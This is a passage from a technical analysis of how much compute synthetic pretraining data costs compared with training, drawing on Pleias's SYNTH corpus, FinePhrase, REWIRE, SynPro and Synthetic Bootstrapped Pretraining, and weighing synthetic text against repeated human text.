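Pretraining differs from this experiment in ways that favour the stronger generator. Bansal and colleagues had the correct answer to every problem, whereas the K2 Team, for example, left most of its synthetic text unverified. Without known answers to check against, a weak generator's wrong solutions end up in the training set. Bansal and colleagues also trained for the same number of steps on both datasets. In pretraining, a developer who generates three times as many tokens usually wants to train on them all, which triples the training compute for that text. And if a small model can't solve a problem, extra attempts waste compute.

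### Training a small generator

Developers can distil both judges and generators. To distil a generator, they have a frontier model (one of the most capable available) write a few thousand examples, then fine-tune a small model on them to write the full corpus. Fine-tuned generators produced SYNTH, an 80-billion-token dataset, in this way.

Teaching a small model to rewrite text from a larger model's examples takes little compute or money. Suppose GPT-4o writes 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. At the batch price Lambert estimated in 2024, the output would cost about $375. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model for one pass over these examples and their source texts would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than two hours on one H100. Using that model to rewrite 72 billion tokens would take about 500 times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

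*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) compared this method, using 50,000 rewrites by GPT-4o, with reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the generator wrote eight versions of each of about 41,000 web pages. A version earned a higher reward if it scored better for quality than the original, kept its meaning and structure, and wasn't much longer. The table gives results for a 400-million-parameter model that trained on equal amounts of web text and rewrites by Qwen3-4B. The scores use the same scale and almost the same tests as those for REWIRE.

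| How the generator learned to rephrase | Score |
|---|---|
| No rephrased text | 18.9 |
| Prompt only | 19.8 |
| Detailed prompt only | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o examples | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o examples and a detailed prompt | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o examples, then reinforcement learning | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 21.7 |

The examples helped only when the prompt also described the goals, and even then only slightly. Yu and Xiong suspect that GPT-4o's rewrites help with factual questions but make the generator less useful for other tasks. Small models can already rephrase fairly well, and this result is evidence against having them copy a frontier model's style. Examples may help more with a task that a small model can't do from a prompt, such as writing solutions in an unfamiliar format.

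A 1-billion-parameter generator trained with reinforcement learning did better than REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter one. A 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 36.7 when trained with the small generator's rewrites, 35.6 with REWIRE's and 35.4 with web text alone. The comparison isn't exact, because Yu and Xiong took the REWIRE text from a published dataset that started from a different sample of pages. With rewrites from a 4-billion-parameter generator trained in the same way, the model scored 36.3, so the extra parameters again brought no clear benefit.

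Reinforcement learning takes more compute than learning from examples. If the pages and rewrites averaged 1,000 tokens and the generator went through the set once, training it took roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including the scoring. This is about 5% of the compute the 1-billion-parameter generator then used to rewrite 72 billion tokens. If it rewrote a trillion tokens, the training would add about 0.3%. The figure is this low because the training started from an existing model. Training Roberts and colleagues' generator from scratch took thousands of times as much compute.

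### What generator size does to the ratio

If a generator with a few billion parameters is good enough for every trained model, R falls as the trained model grows. The table assumes that half the training text is rephrased, that sources and rewrites are equally long, and that the developer keeps all the output and uses it once. The three trained models in the table have the same sizes as the smallest K2-Horizon model, Marin's model and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

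| Active parameters of the generator | R for a trained model with 3.7 billion active parameters | 23 billion | 55 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 12 billion | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 70 billion | 6.3 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| Same as the trained model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a 3-billion-parameter generator, rephrasing half the corpus adds 27% to the compute for the small model but only 2% for the largest.

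The table extends well beyond the scale of the experiments. The largest model in any test of generator size had 6.2 billion parameters and was trained on 21 billion tokens, about a thousandth as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra. Small flaws in a generator's text, such as a narrow range of phrasing, might matter more over trillions of tokens. NVIDIA used a 12-billion-parameter generator for Nemotron-CC, and even a generator of that size would keep R below 0.1 for a model as large as Nemotron 3 Ultra.

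R is less likely to fall when the generator writes reasoning text. As trained models improve, they learn less from easy problems, so the generator has to solve harder ones. If its active parameters must grow in proportion to the trained model's to do this, R stays the same at every scale. But generators can also improve without using more active parameters. Bansal and colleagues note that the gap between small and large models has been narrowing, and a mixture-of-experts generator can add parameters without using more of them per token. R can therefore still fall if generators of a given active size improve faster than the problems get harder.

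A small amount of reasoning text can account for most of the generation compute. Suppose a model with 55 billion active parameters trains on a corpus that is 40% rephrased text and 10% reasoning text. A 3-billion-parameter generator produces the rephrased text, and a generator the same size as the model produces the reasoning. Even if the reasoning involves no prompts or rejected attempts, R is about 0.05, and the reasoning takes 70% of the generation compute. If only a quarter of the reasoning tokens pass checking, R rises to about 0.15 and the reasoning's share rises to 90%.

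## What a complete synthetic corpus has cost

The values of R so far rest on benchmark speeds and assumed prompt lengths. The French company Pleias has published GPU-hours for all the work on SYNTH, its dataset of about 80 billion tokens, from fine-tuning the generators to training models on the finished text. The generators had about 12 billion parameters and the largest trained model uses about 1 billion per token, so the formula predicts that generation took much more compute than training. It did, and the ratio of GPU-hours is about twice what the simplest version of the formula gives.

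### How Pleias built SYNTH

Pleias started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's volunteers had listed 50,000 of them as vital topics, and Pleias added 8,698 on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps it found when testing early models. For most articles it used only the introduction. The selected passages total about 80 million tokens, so the generators wrote roughly 1,000 tokens for every source token. Rephrasing good web pages for Nemotron-CC produced about 3.4 tokens per source token.

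Pleias generated the text with two small models that it had fine-tuned from Gemma 3 12B. According to *It's All Training*, the company trained them on 81,264 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, totalling 133 million tokens. One model reads a passage and a set of random constraints, such as the language, the difficulty and the kind of person asking, and writes a question. The other reads the question, the passage and a related passage found by a search program, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The finished document contains the question, reasoning and answer, but not the passages.

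Pleias put every passage through this process 100 times with different constraints. A paragraph about the Roman general Scipio Africanus might lead to a simple question in French from a casual reader, then a difficult one in English from a historian. A fifth of the questions are false, absurd or ambiguous, and the right response is to correct them or decline to answer. Pleias also generated other text, including multiple-choice questions, translations, poems and answers based on up to ten supplied passages. For arithmetic, a program changed the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and recalculated the solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the explanations.

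### The GPU-hours

Producing the final corpus took 6,145 hours on H100 GPUs, or about $12,300 at $2 an hour. The whole project took 16,044:

| Work | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 10,804 |
| Training models | 4,936 |
| Fine-tuning | 195 |
| Evaluation | 71 |
| Preparing passages for search | 39 |

At least 4,659 of the generation hours, or 43%, produced text that isn't in the final corpus. Fine-tuning took about 1% of the total, which fits the earlier estimate that fine-tuning a small generator takes little compute. The Gemini responses are not in the table because Google's computers produced them. Generating 133 million output tokens would cost about $1,000 at the 2024 batch price for GPT-4o and about $3,300 at the current price for Claude Opus, plus a charge for the prompts.

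Other published figures for SYNTH differ. Pleias's announcement of the dataset, *SYNTH* (2025), gave 20,000 H100-hours for the whole project, and a comparison in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* lists 4,000 for the corpus. The figures of 6,145 and 16,044 are probably the most reliable because Pleias compiled them from the records of every job on its clusters.

### The comparison with web text

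Pleias trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same design and number of training steps, one on SYNTH and two on human text. It trained one of the human-text models for about 17 passes over FineWiki, a copy of English Wikipedia with about 9 billion tokens, and the other for 1.2 passes over FinePDFs-Edu, which contains about 130 billion tokens from educational PDFs. Neither human-text model could give valid answers to multiple-choice questions after pretraining, so Pleias trained both further on about 100 million tokens of conversations and test questions.

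| Training text | Pretraining GPU-hours | Post-training GPU-hours | Share of generation | Total | Multiple choice (22 tests) | Open-ended (8 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 843 | none | 1,536 | 2,379 | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| FineWiki | 941 | 4 | none | 945 | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| FinePDFs-Edu | 1,015 | 4 | none | 1,019 | 25.1% | 13.5% |

The summary of *It's All Training* describes this as a win for SYNTH "at iso-compute" (with equal compute). The three training runs used similar amounts of compute, but generating SYNTH took another 6,145 GPU-hours, which Pleias divides equally among the four models it trained on the corpus. Including that share, the SYNTH model took 2.5 times as many GPU-hours as the FineWiki model and 2.3 times as many as the FinePDFs-Edu model. If it had been the only model trained on SYNTH, it would have taken about seven times as many as either.

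The experiment therefore shows that SYNTH is better training text per GPU-hour of training, but not how well the human text would do with the same total GPU-hours. A developer with 2,379 GPU-hours and no synthetic text could train a larger model, or train on more than twice as much human text. Either approach might score well above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

Some indirect evidence suggests that SYNTH would still compare well. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of about the same size, scores 4.7 points higher than the SYNTH model on multiple choice and 0.7 points higher on open-ended questions, but its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. At the speed of Pleias's run, that training would take about 190,000 GPU-hours, 27 times as many as the SYNTH model took, including all the GPU-hours used to generate its data. The comparison is only rough because the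 two models differ in many other ways.

SYNTH also resembles the tests more than web text does. It consists largely of questions and answers, some of them multiple choice, and Pleias chose some of the source articles in response to test results. Hugging Face's researchers used different tests and got a much worse result. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 21 billion tokens of SYNTH scored 10.0, compared with 13.8 for the web dataset DCLM and 10.3 for Cosmopedia. In those tests, the model continues a text after three examples, which may suit a model trained on web pages better than one trained to reason before it answers.

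Generating the reasoning in SYNTH takes extra compute, and Pleias tested whether it helps. A model trained on the same questions and answers without the reasoning scored 41.8% on multiple choice, almost the same as with it, and 22.0% on open-ended questions, a drop of 2.3 points. The losses were concentrated in a test of common misconceptions and one on nuclear engineering, where scores fell by 9 and 10 points respectively. Recall of facts barely changed, so a developer who mainly wants a model to memorise facts could leave out the reasoning and save compute. Pleias trained each version only once, so small differences may be chance.

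### Topics outside the source articles

The researchers tested the models' factual recall by asking about Wikipedia topics and checking each statement against the article. They measured precision, the share of checkable statements that were correct. On 500 topics from the source articles, Pleias's mixture-of-experts model, which has about 1 billion active parameters, declined to answer 20% of the time and had a precision of 82%. On 600 topics from other articles, it declined 67% of the time and its precision fell to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model with the same number of active parameters, declined only 7% of the time on the second set and had a precision of 81%.

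About half of the 600 topics are mentioned somewhere in SYNTH, since Wikipedia articles often refer to one another. On the 302 topics whose titles never appear in it, Pleias's model declined 74% of the time and had a precision of 55%.

The 6,145 GPU-hours produced a corpus that teaches a fixed list of topics, and covering more topics would take more compute. On average, the corpus took about six GPU-minutes per source article. The researchers drew the 600 topics from a pool of 41,927 well-written articles outside the source list. Covering all of those at the same average rate would take another 4,400 GPU-hours, and more if Pleias used the full articles. The OLMoE model learned many of the same topics from web text, which did not have to be generated.

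### Checking the formula

The 600-million-parameter model read SYNTH almost exactly twice. If we count only the output of a 12-billion-parameter generator, with nothing discarded and no other models to share the cost, the formula gives:

R = (12 / 0.594) / (3 × 2) ≈ 3.4

The measured ratio is 6,145 / 843, or 7.3. The difference is a factor of about 2.2, probably because reading prompts also takes compute and GPU utilisation is lower during generation.

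We can estimate the number of prompt tokens from the pipeline's design. The question-writing model processed 80 million tokens of passages 100 times, or 8 billion tokens. The answer-writing model processed the same passages again, each with a related passage of perhaps the same length, which adds 16 billion. Together these give a p of 0.3 over the whole corpus. For the documents based on supplied passages, Pleias reused the questions with up to ten passages each. If it used ten passages for every question, the prompts would add another 80 billion tokens and p would be 1.3. That alone would slightly more than close the gap.

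Utilisation explains what the prompts don't. Generating 80 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 9% of the 16-bit peak capacity of 6,145 GPU-hours. By the same measure, the training run reached 19%. Pleias reports about 30% for that run at steady speed, probably because it includes attention and leaves out interruptions. With a p of 0.3, generation would have reached about 11%, which is plausible for decode.

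Discarded text has the same effect on R as longer prompts. The announcement mentions that dropping bad reasoning improved the models even though it left less data, but doesn't give the fraction of text kept. Pleias estimates that the corpus took 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would mean the generators processed about 1.3 prompt or discarded tokens for every token in the corpus. The estimate assumes 20% utilisation because the company didn't record utilisation for every job.

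### Extrapolating to trillions of tokens

At SYNTH's rate, generating a trillion tokens would take about 77,000 H100-hours, or $154,000 at $2 an hour. This falls between the benchmark results for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 3 27B on the same chip. The figures below are extrapolations from a corpus of 80 billion tokens, and nobody has run this pipeline at a larger scale.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 4.2 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Generating all 10 trillion tokens with Pleias's pipeline would take about 770,000 H100-hours, so R would be 0.18. If the model read 5 trillion tokens twice, only 5 trillion would have to be generated, and R would be 0.09. R is much lower here than for a 600-million-parameter model, where the same pipeline took seven times as many GPU-hours as training.

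The formula gives 0.04 for the single-pass case if we count only output. The result in GPU-hours is higher because a large training run at 40% utilisation does about 4.6 times as much counted arithmetic per GPU-hour as Pleias's generators did.

There may be enough source text to generate 10 trillion tokens. At 1,000 generated tokens per source token, that would take about 10 billion source tokens, slightly more than FineWiki contains. But Pleias began with the most important articles, and a developer working from all of Wikipedia would use most of the compute on obscure ones.

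*It's All Training* states that SYNTH's exercises suit small models, and that a larger general-purpose model would need a new pipeline with code and long tasks involving tools. If generating this harder text required a 70-billion-parameter model running at the same efficiency, R would rise from 0.18 to about 1.1.

### What other corpora have cost

Few developers publish the GPU-hours they use to generate synthetic text. The table lists Pleias's figure, the figures for FinePhrase, Cosmopedia and REWIRE from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, and an estimate for a set of rewritten programs from *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025).

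| Corpus | Generator | Tokens | H100-hours | H100-hours per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2-1.7B | 486 billion | 14,700 | 30,000 |
| SYNTH | Mostly Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 80 billion | 6,145 | 77,000 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral-8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | over 400,000 |
| Rewritten programs | not listed | 38 billion | 23,700 | 626,000 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | 352,000 | 880,000 |

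The compute used per token varies by a factor of 29, and generator size explains only part of this. Mixtral, which generated Cosmopedia, has about 13 billion active parameters, close to the number in SYNTH's generators, but Cosmopedia took at least five times as many GPU-hours per token. Cosmopedia is an early dataset, and software for generating text has improved a lot since. Mixtral's inactive weights also take up memory that could otherwise hold a larger batch.

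REWIRE used a lot of compute even for a 70-billion-parameter generator. At the speed NVIDIA measured for Llama 3.3 70B on the H100, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 50,000 GPU-hours, a seventh of the listed figure. The gap is partly due to the generator reasoning about each page before rewriting it. The table also doesn't account for filtering. Nguyen and colleagues kept only the best tenth of the rewrites in their experiments, so if the 400 billion tokens are unfiltered, each trillion tokens kept would take about 8.8 million GPU-hours.

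The estimate for the rewritten programs assumes that each GPU writes about 750 tokens per second, which is slow compared with the benchmarks. The researchers also had a language model score the same number of programs, which took 19,477 GPU-hours, or 82% as many as the rewriting. Scoring took so much compute because the model wrote an average of 1,271 tokens about each program.

The figure for FinePhrase assumes the benchmarked speed. If all 100 GPUs had been in use for the two weeks the job ran, the job would have taken 33,600 GPU-hours, or 69,000 per trillion tokens. That is nearly as many as SYNTH, although FinePhrase's generator is one seventh the size. The true figure is lower because some workers had stopped, but the calculation shows how far a job on a busy cluster can exceed an estimate.

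Public information allows only rough estimates for the largest corpora. Su and colleagues report that Nemotron-CC's 12-billion-parameter generator produced 1.87 trillion tokens. At SYNTH's rate, this would take about 144,000 H100-hours, but the actual run was probably faster because it used 8-bit arithmetic.

DatologyAI reports that it generated the 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large on clusters that peaked at 2,048 H100s, but doesn't say how long this took. At SYNTH's rate, it would take about 616,000 GPU-hours, or 12.5 days on all 2,048 GPUs. At FinePhrase's benchmarked rate, it would take about 242,000 GPU-hours, or five days. Sirovatka and colleagues report that the model has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 930,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If DatologyAI's generators were about as fast as those used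 for FinePhrase and SYNTH, generation would have added between 26% and 66% to the training compute.

Public projects are now planning on a similar scale. EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body, describes a project called SynthScale that budgets about 2.9 million H100-hours for synthetic data. This would be enough to generate about 38 trillion tokens at SYNTH's rate, but fewer than 5 trillion at the rate for the rewritten programs. The project plans to generate reasoning data, which tends to be slow to produce.

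### Sharing the cost among models and passes

Pleias's four models show how much R depends on the number of models trained on the same text. The table gives R in GPU-hours, first with all the generation attributed to one model and then with a quarter attributed to each. The pretraining time for the mixture-of-experts model is an estimate based on its size, training tokens and utilisation.

| Model (active parameters) | Tokens read | Pretraining GPU-hours | R, full cost | R, quarter share |
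|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monad (56 million) | 180 billion | 176 | 35 | 8.7 |
| Baguettotron-350M (321 million) | 199 billion | 864 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Baguettotron-600M (594 million) | 158 billion | 843 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Baguettotron-MoE (1.05 billion) | 50 billion | about 500 | 12 | 3.0 |

For the four models together, R is about 2.6. Dividing Pleias's generation compute in proportion to pretraining time, rather than equally, would raise the 600-million-parameter model's share from 1,536 to about 2,170 GPU-hours and bring its total to roughly three times that of either web-text model.

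R would fall below 1 if the corpus were used to train eight models like the 600-million-parameter one, or a single such model for more than 14 passes. Pleias's model was still improving at the end of its second pass, but later passes usually improve a model less. Training a larger model would also lower R. At the same utilisation, a model with about 4.3 billion parameters trained on SYNTH for two passes would have an R of 1.

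OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* project plans this kind of reuse for an open multilingual dataset. It aims to generate at least 1 trillion tokens and train several 8-billion-parameter models on up to 1 trillion tokens of mixed human and synthetic text. If all the training text were synthetic and took as much compute to generate as SYNTH, R would be about 2.3 for one model and 0.46 for five.

Once a developer releases a corpus, other people can train on it without generating anything. Roberts and colleagues, for example, took the rewrites for some of their experiments from FinePhrase. They count all the compute used to generate the rewrites toward each run, which suits a developer who has to produce the text for a single model. Someone who downloads SYNTH needs only the 843 GPU-hours of training, so for that person the comparison at equal compute is fair.

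### Costs missing from these accounts

Pleias's figure of 6,145 GPU-hours excludes the training of Gemma 3 12B, which is reasonable because the model is public. It also excludes the compute for the Gemini responses, which outsiders can't estimate because Google doesn't publish that model's size.

Some totals also exclude time when GPUs are in use but not producing text. The estimate for the rewritten programs, for instance, leaves out the time spent starting the software and loading the model. GPU-hours don't cover CPUs, storage or salaries.

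Development is often the largest item missing from compute totals. The 90 experiments Hugging Face ran to find the recipe for FinePhrase took 12.7 GPU-years, or about 111,000 GPU-hours, more than seven times the compute used to generate the dataset. Including them would raise FinePhrase's compute per trillion tokens from 30,000 GPU-hours to about 260,000. Hugging Face published the prompts and results, so developers who want more text of the same kind can skip most of those experiments, but they would have to run new ones for something different, such as long programming tasks.

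## What a synthetic token is worth in training

FinePhrase used about 30,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens generated and REWIRE about 880,000, but neither figure measures how much a model learns from the text. The developer also has to train on the tokens, which often takes more compute than generating them. A model with 23 billion active parameters takes 138 billion FLOP to train on one token, while a 3-billion-parameter generator that reads one prompt token per output token takes only 12 billion FLOP to write it. If the model learns half as much from that token as from a fresh token of human text, the developer needs two synthetic tokens, or 300 billion FLOP, to get the benefit of one fresh token. A 30-billion-parameter generator takes 120 billion FLOP to write a token, but if its text is as good as fresh human text, the total is 258 billion.

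### Measuring worth in effective tokens

Researchers measure the worth of training data in effective tokens, the number of fresh human-text tokens that would give the same performance if a model trained on them once. To find this number, they train models of one size on increasing amounts of fresh text and plot performance against the number of tokens. They then find the point on the curve where performance matches that of the run they want to value. If a model trained on 50 billion tokens of mixed text performs like one trained on 30 billion fresh tokens, the mixed text is worth 30 billion effective tokens.

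The estimated worth of a synthetic token depends on the test, because a dataset can help a lot with answering questions and only a little with predicting ordinary prose. The estimate also becomes less precise as training text grows plentiful, because test scores then rise more slowly with each added token, and a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can correspond to billions of tokens.

### The value of another pass

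Synthetic text has to compete with repetition, since a developer short of text can train on the same human text again without running a generator. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. For k passes over U tokens of human text, they estimate:

**effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − exp(−(k − 1) / 15))]**

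The formula approximates a simple sum, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes out. Each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, here about 94%, so the total approaches a limit. For 100 billion tokens of human text, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens read (billions) | Effective tokens (billions) | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
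| 2 | 200 | 197 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 400 | 372 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 800 | 659 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,489 | 0.36 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,600 | 0 |

The first few repeats of a text are nearly as good for training as fresh text. Training an 8.7-billion-parameter model with four passes over 44 billion tokens gave a loss (error in predicting new text) only 0.5% higher than training it with one pass over 178 billion tokens.

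Too many passes over the same data can raise loss, which this formula doesn't account for. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise partway through some runs, including those with 44 passes, and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same for text repeated too often. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that effective-token formulas explained about 63% of the variation in loss across runs with several passes, while formulas that add a penalty for repetition explained 95% to 99%.

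Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided fitting a formula for effective tokens and read them directly off measured curves. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after roughly this many passes:

**passes ≈ 2.7 × (tokens read / parameters)^0.24**

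This point comes at about five passes for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten for one trained on 300. Under the 2023 formula, it comes at about 25 passes for every model. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the final loss was higher than after a single pass over the same text.

They also found that repetition does more harm as the number of extra passes grows, and less harm when there is more unique text per parameter. When every model had the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. When the amount of text grew with the model, the best number stayed near 4 for web pages. If developers keep enlarging their models while the supply of human text stays roughly fixed, repetition will become less useful and synthetic text more attractive.

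These models are small, and Chai and Xiong trained them without weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the repetition penalty by about 70%. Synthetic text can therefore look more valuable than it is when compared with a poorly tuned run on repeated data.

Varying the form of repeated text can help even without a generator. Chai and Xiong split the same text into different tokens on each pass. This made results slightly worse with up to four passes, but with 16 passes it lowered loss by 0.154 bits per byte, which removed most of the harm from the extra repetition. Rephrasing varies the text much more, but it requires running a model.

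### SynPro

Yu and Xiong, who developed RePro, take this idea further in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. Their method, SynPro, alternates between training the model and generating new text for it. They trained models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, mostly on 10% of the human text that the Chinchilla rule calls for.

Yu and Xiong build two generators from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, an open 1-billion-parameter model. One rephrases each human document, and the other reformats it, for example as a question with an answer. The model being pretrained trains on the human and synthetic text together until its loss on a separate reference set stops falling. Yu and Xiong then update the generators by reinforcement learning, generate a new batch from the same documents and add it to the training set. The model stopped improving after three rounds.

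The generators are trained with three rewards, including ones for quality and faithfulness. A small language model scores quality by rating the writing on 13 criteria. To count as faithful, a rephrased document must meet RePro's conditions on meaning, structure and length. For a reformatted document, a judge model checks that the question is on topic and the answer is correct.

The third reward, influence, has three times the weight of each of the others. It favours documents from which the model can still learn something useful. To score them, Yu and Xiong train a copy of the model on the reference set once, then measure how much easier each document has become to predict. This takes only two forward passes per document, whereas training the model on each document and measuring its improvement on the reference set would require a training step for each. For small updates the two methods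 give about the same result, because both depend on how closely the parameter changes from the document match those from the reference set.

The table compares SynPro with repetition. All token counts are in billions.

| Trained model | Human text | Read with repetition | Effective with repetition | Read with SynPro | Effective with SynPro | SynPro's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million (5% of optimum) | 0.4 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 3.4 |
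| 400 million (10%) | 0.8 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 48.0 | 34.1 | 5.2 |
| 400 million (15%) | 1.2 | 17.5 | 7.9 | 61.2 | 67.6 | 8.6 |
| 1.1 billion (10%) | 2.2 | 39.3 | 15.5 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 3.7 |
| 2 billion (10%) | 4.0 | 52.4 | 21.8 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 3.4 |

At the 10% level, SynPro gave 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition. RePro, which also rephrases but never updates its generator during training, gave 1.4 to 1.7 times as many. Each run continued until it stopped improving, so the SynPro models also trained for longer. Training longer on repeated data wouldn't have helped, because those models got worse once they had stopped improving.

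In three of the five cases, SynPro's effective token count exceeds the number of tokens the model read, which would make the average token slightly better than a fresh human-written one. This result depends on small differences in score. The 400-million-parameter model trained on fresh text scored 51.2% after 48.0 billion tokens and 51.3% after 61.2 billion, so about a tenth of a point corresponded to 13 billion tokens.

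The measured value of a synthetic token also depends on the test. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro beat fresh text by 5 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, it closed only about half the gap between repetition and fresh text. Reformatted documents look like questions and answers, so effective tokens measured on question tests probably overstate the model's general improvement. But SynPro also lowered loss on three collections of ordinary text by 3% to 5% compared with repetition, so some of the improvement was general.

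Yu and Xiong removed or replaced parts of the method for the 400-million-parameter model with 0.8 billion tokens of human text:

| Version | Effective tokens as a multiple of repetition |
|---|---|
| Full method | 5.2 |
| Generators start from the trained model instead of OLMo2 | 4.8 |
| Only the latest batch of synthetic text | 2.8 |
| No influence reward | 2.7 |
| Nemotron-CC prompts with the original OLMo2 model | 2.3 |
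| No rephrasing | 2.2 |
| No reinforcement learning | 2.1 |
| No faithfulness reward | 2.1 |
| No reformatting | 1.8 |
| No quality reward | 1.7 |

Prompting an ordinary small model doubled the effective tokens, and training that model with all three rewards raised the multiple to more than five. That training used only 12% of the experiment's GPU-hours. Generators built from the trained model itself did almost as well (second row), which suggests that little of the benefit came from knowledge in OLMo2. Some outside information still entered through the judge models and the reference set.

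### Why SynPro has two generation shares

For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, the project took 614 H100-hours: 29 to train the generators, 89 to generate the text and 496 to pretrain the model. The first two make up the 19% share for data production mentioned earlier. Another table in the same paper lists 29.8 hours for synthesis and 19.2 for pretraining, which puts synthesis at 61% of the total.

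The second table covers one round of generation and training on 2.2 billion tokens, the size of the human corpus. The complete run had three rounds of generation, which took about 89 hours (3 × 29.8). The model was trained on 56.8 billion tokens, nearly 26 times as many as in the table. At 19.2 hours per 2.2 billion tokens, that would take close to the 496 hours reported. Generation's low share thus depends on heavy reuse of the synthetic text, which is the term e in the formula for R. With fewer passes over the same text, the share would rise towards the per-pass figure.

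### Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining

SynPro's largest run covered 70 billion tokens. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on up to a trillion tokens. Its generator learns from the limited human text itself, without a stronger model as a teacher.

The researchers, from Apple and Stanford, first pretrain a model on the human text. They use a search program to find pairs of documents on related subjects, and fine-tune the model to write the second document of a pair when given the first. They then give it documents from the corpus, collect the new ones it writes, and train a fresh model on the human and synthetic text together. The synthetic documents are looser than paraphrases. For example, the fine-tuned model wrote an essay on espresso machines and an article comparing San Diego's coffee with New York's from a forum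 post about San Diego coffeehouses.

Yang and colleagues compared three ways of training on the same number of tokens: 20 passes over the human text, a mixture of human and synthetic text, and a much larger supply of human text. Accuracy is the average over six question-answering tests.

| | 200 billion tokens read | 1 trillion tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Limited human text | 10 billion | 50 billion |
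| Synthetic text, read once | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Accuracy with repetition | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from more human text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |

Synthetic text delivered 42% of the possible improvement at the smaller scale and just under half at the larger one. At a trillion tokens, the comparison model didn't have unlimited data. It trained on 482 billion unique tokens about twice, though the repetition should have hurt it little. The larger experiment also looks weaker on other measures. On OpenWebText2, a collection of ordinary web text, synthetic text improved prediction only a sixth as much as more human text did, compared with about half as much at the smaller scale.

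Yang and colleagues describe the comparison as compute-matched, but they match only the number of tokens the final model reads. This leaves out generation, which took 2,500 hours on B200 GPUs in the smaller experiment and 4,200 in the larger. Pretraining took 11,000 and 59,000 hours, respectively, on Google's v5p chips, which are several times slower than a B200. If prompts and outputs were equally long, the formula gives an R of 0.25 for the smaller experiment and 0.08 for the larger.

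Even that leaves out the largest item, a full pretraining run. The generator starts as the finished repetition model, so a developer has to complete that run before generating anything. Counting it raises R to about 1.25 and 1.08, excluding the fine-tuning. The paper also lists 155 million CPU-hours for finding related documents, which may be a misprint, since it is more than two and a half CPU-hours per document.

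A developer who already has the first model can ignore the compute used to train it. A developer starting from nothing could use the extra compute to train a larger model instead. Yang and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the 10 billion human tokens, which takes twice the compute of the 3-billion-parameter run. This larger model gained 2.7 points over the smaller repetition model. The synthetic-text model gained 2.3 points, using about 2.25 times the compute of a single run in full. However, the synthetic-text model predicted OpenWebText2 better than the larger model did, and it takes less compute to run.

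### Where the information comes from

A generator's output depends on its prompt, its parameters and a stream of random numbers. The random numbers contain no facts about the world, so apart from lucky guesses, any fact in the output comes from the source document or the generator's training text. If neither gives the melting point of a new alloy, repeated rewriting won't supply it. SYNTH's models had this problem when asked about topics outside the source articles.

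A checker can add information by separating right guesses from wrong ones. Suppose a generator attempts a proof a hundred times and Lean accepts one attempt. The accepted proof is useful training text that the generator couldn't have picked out by itself. Running code can do the same, but most pretraining text can't be checked this way.

Rewriting still helps because a model doesn't learn everything in a text from training on it. For example, a model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A, as Yang and colleagues point out. A rewrite that says "B is A" adds no new information, but it helps the model learn the fact in that direction. The developer is in effect using generation compute to make up for inefficient training, so a better training method could make synthetic text less valuable.

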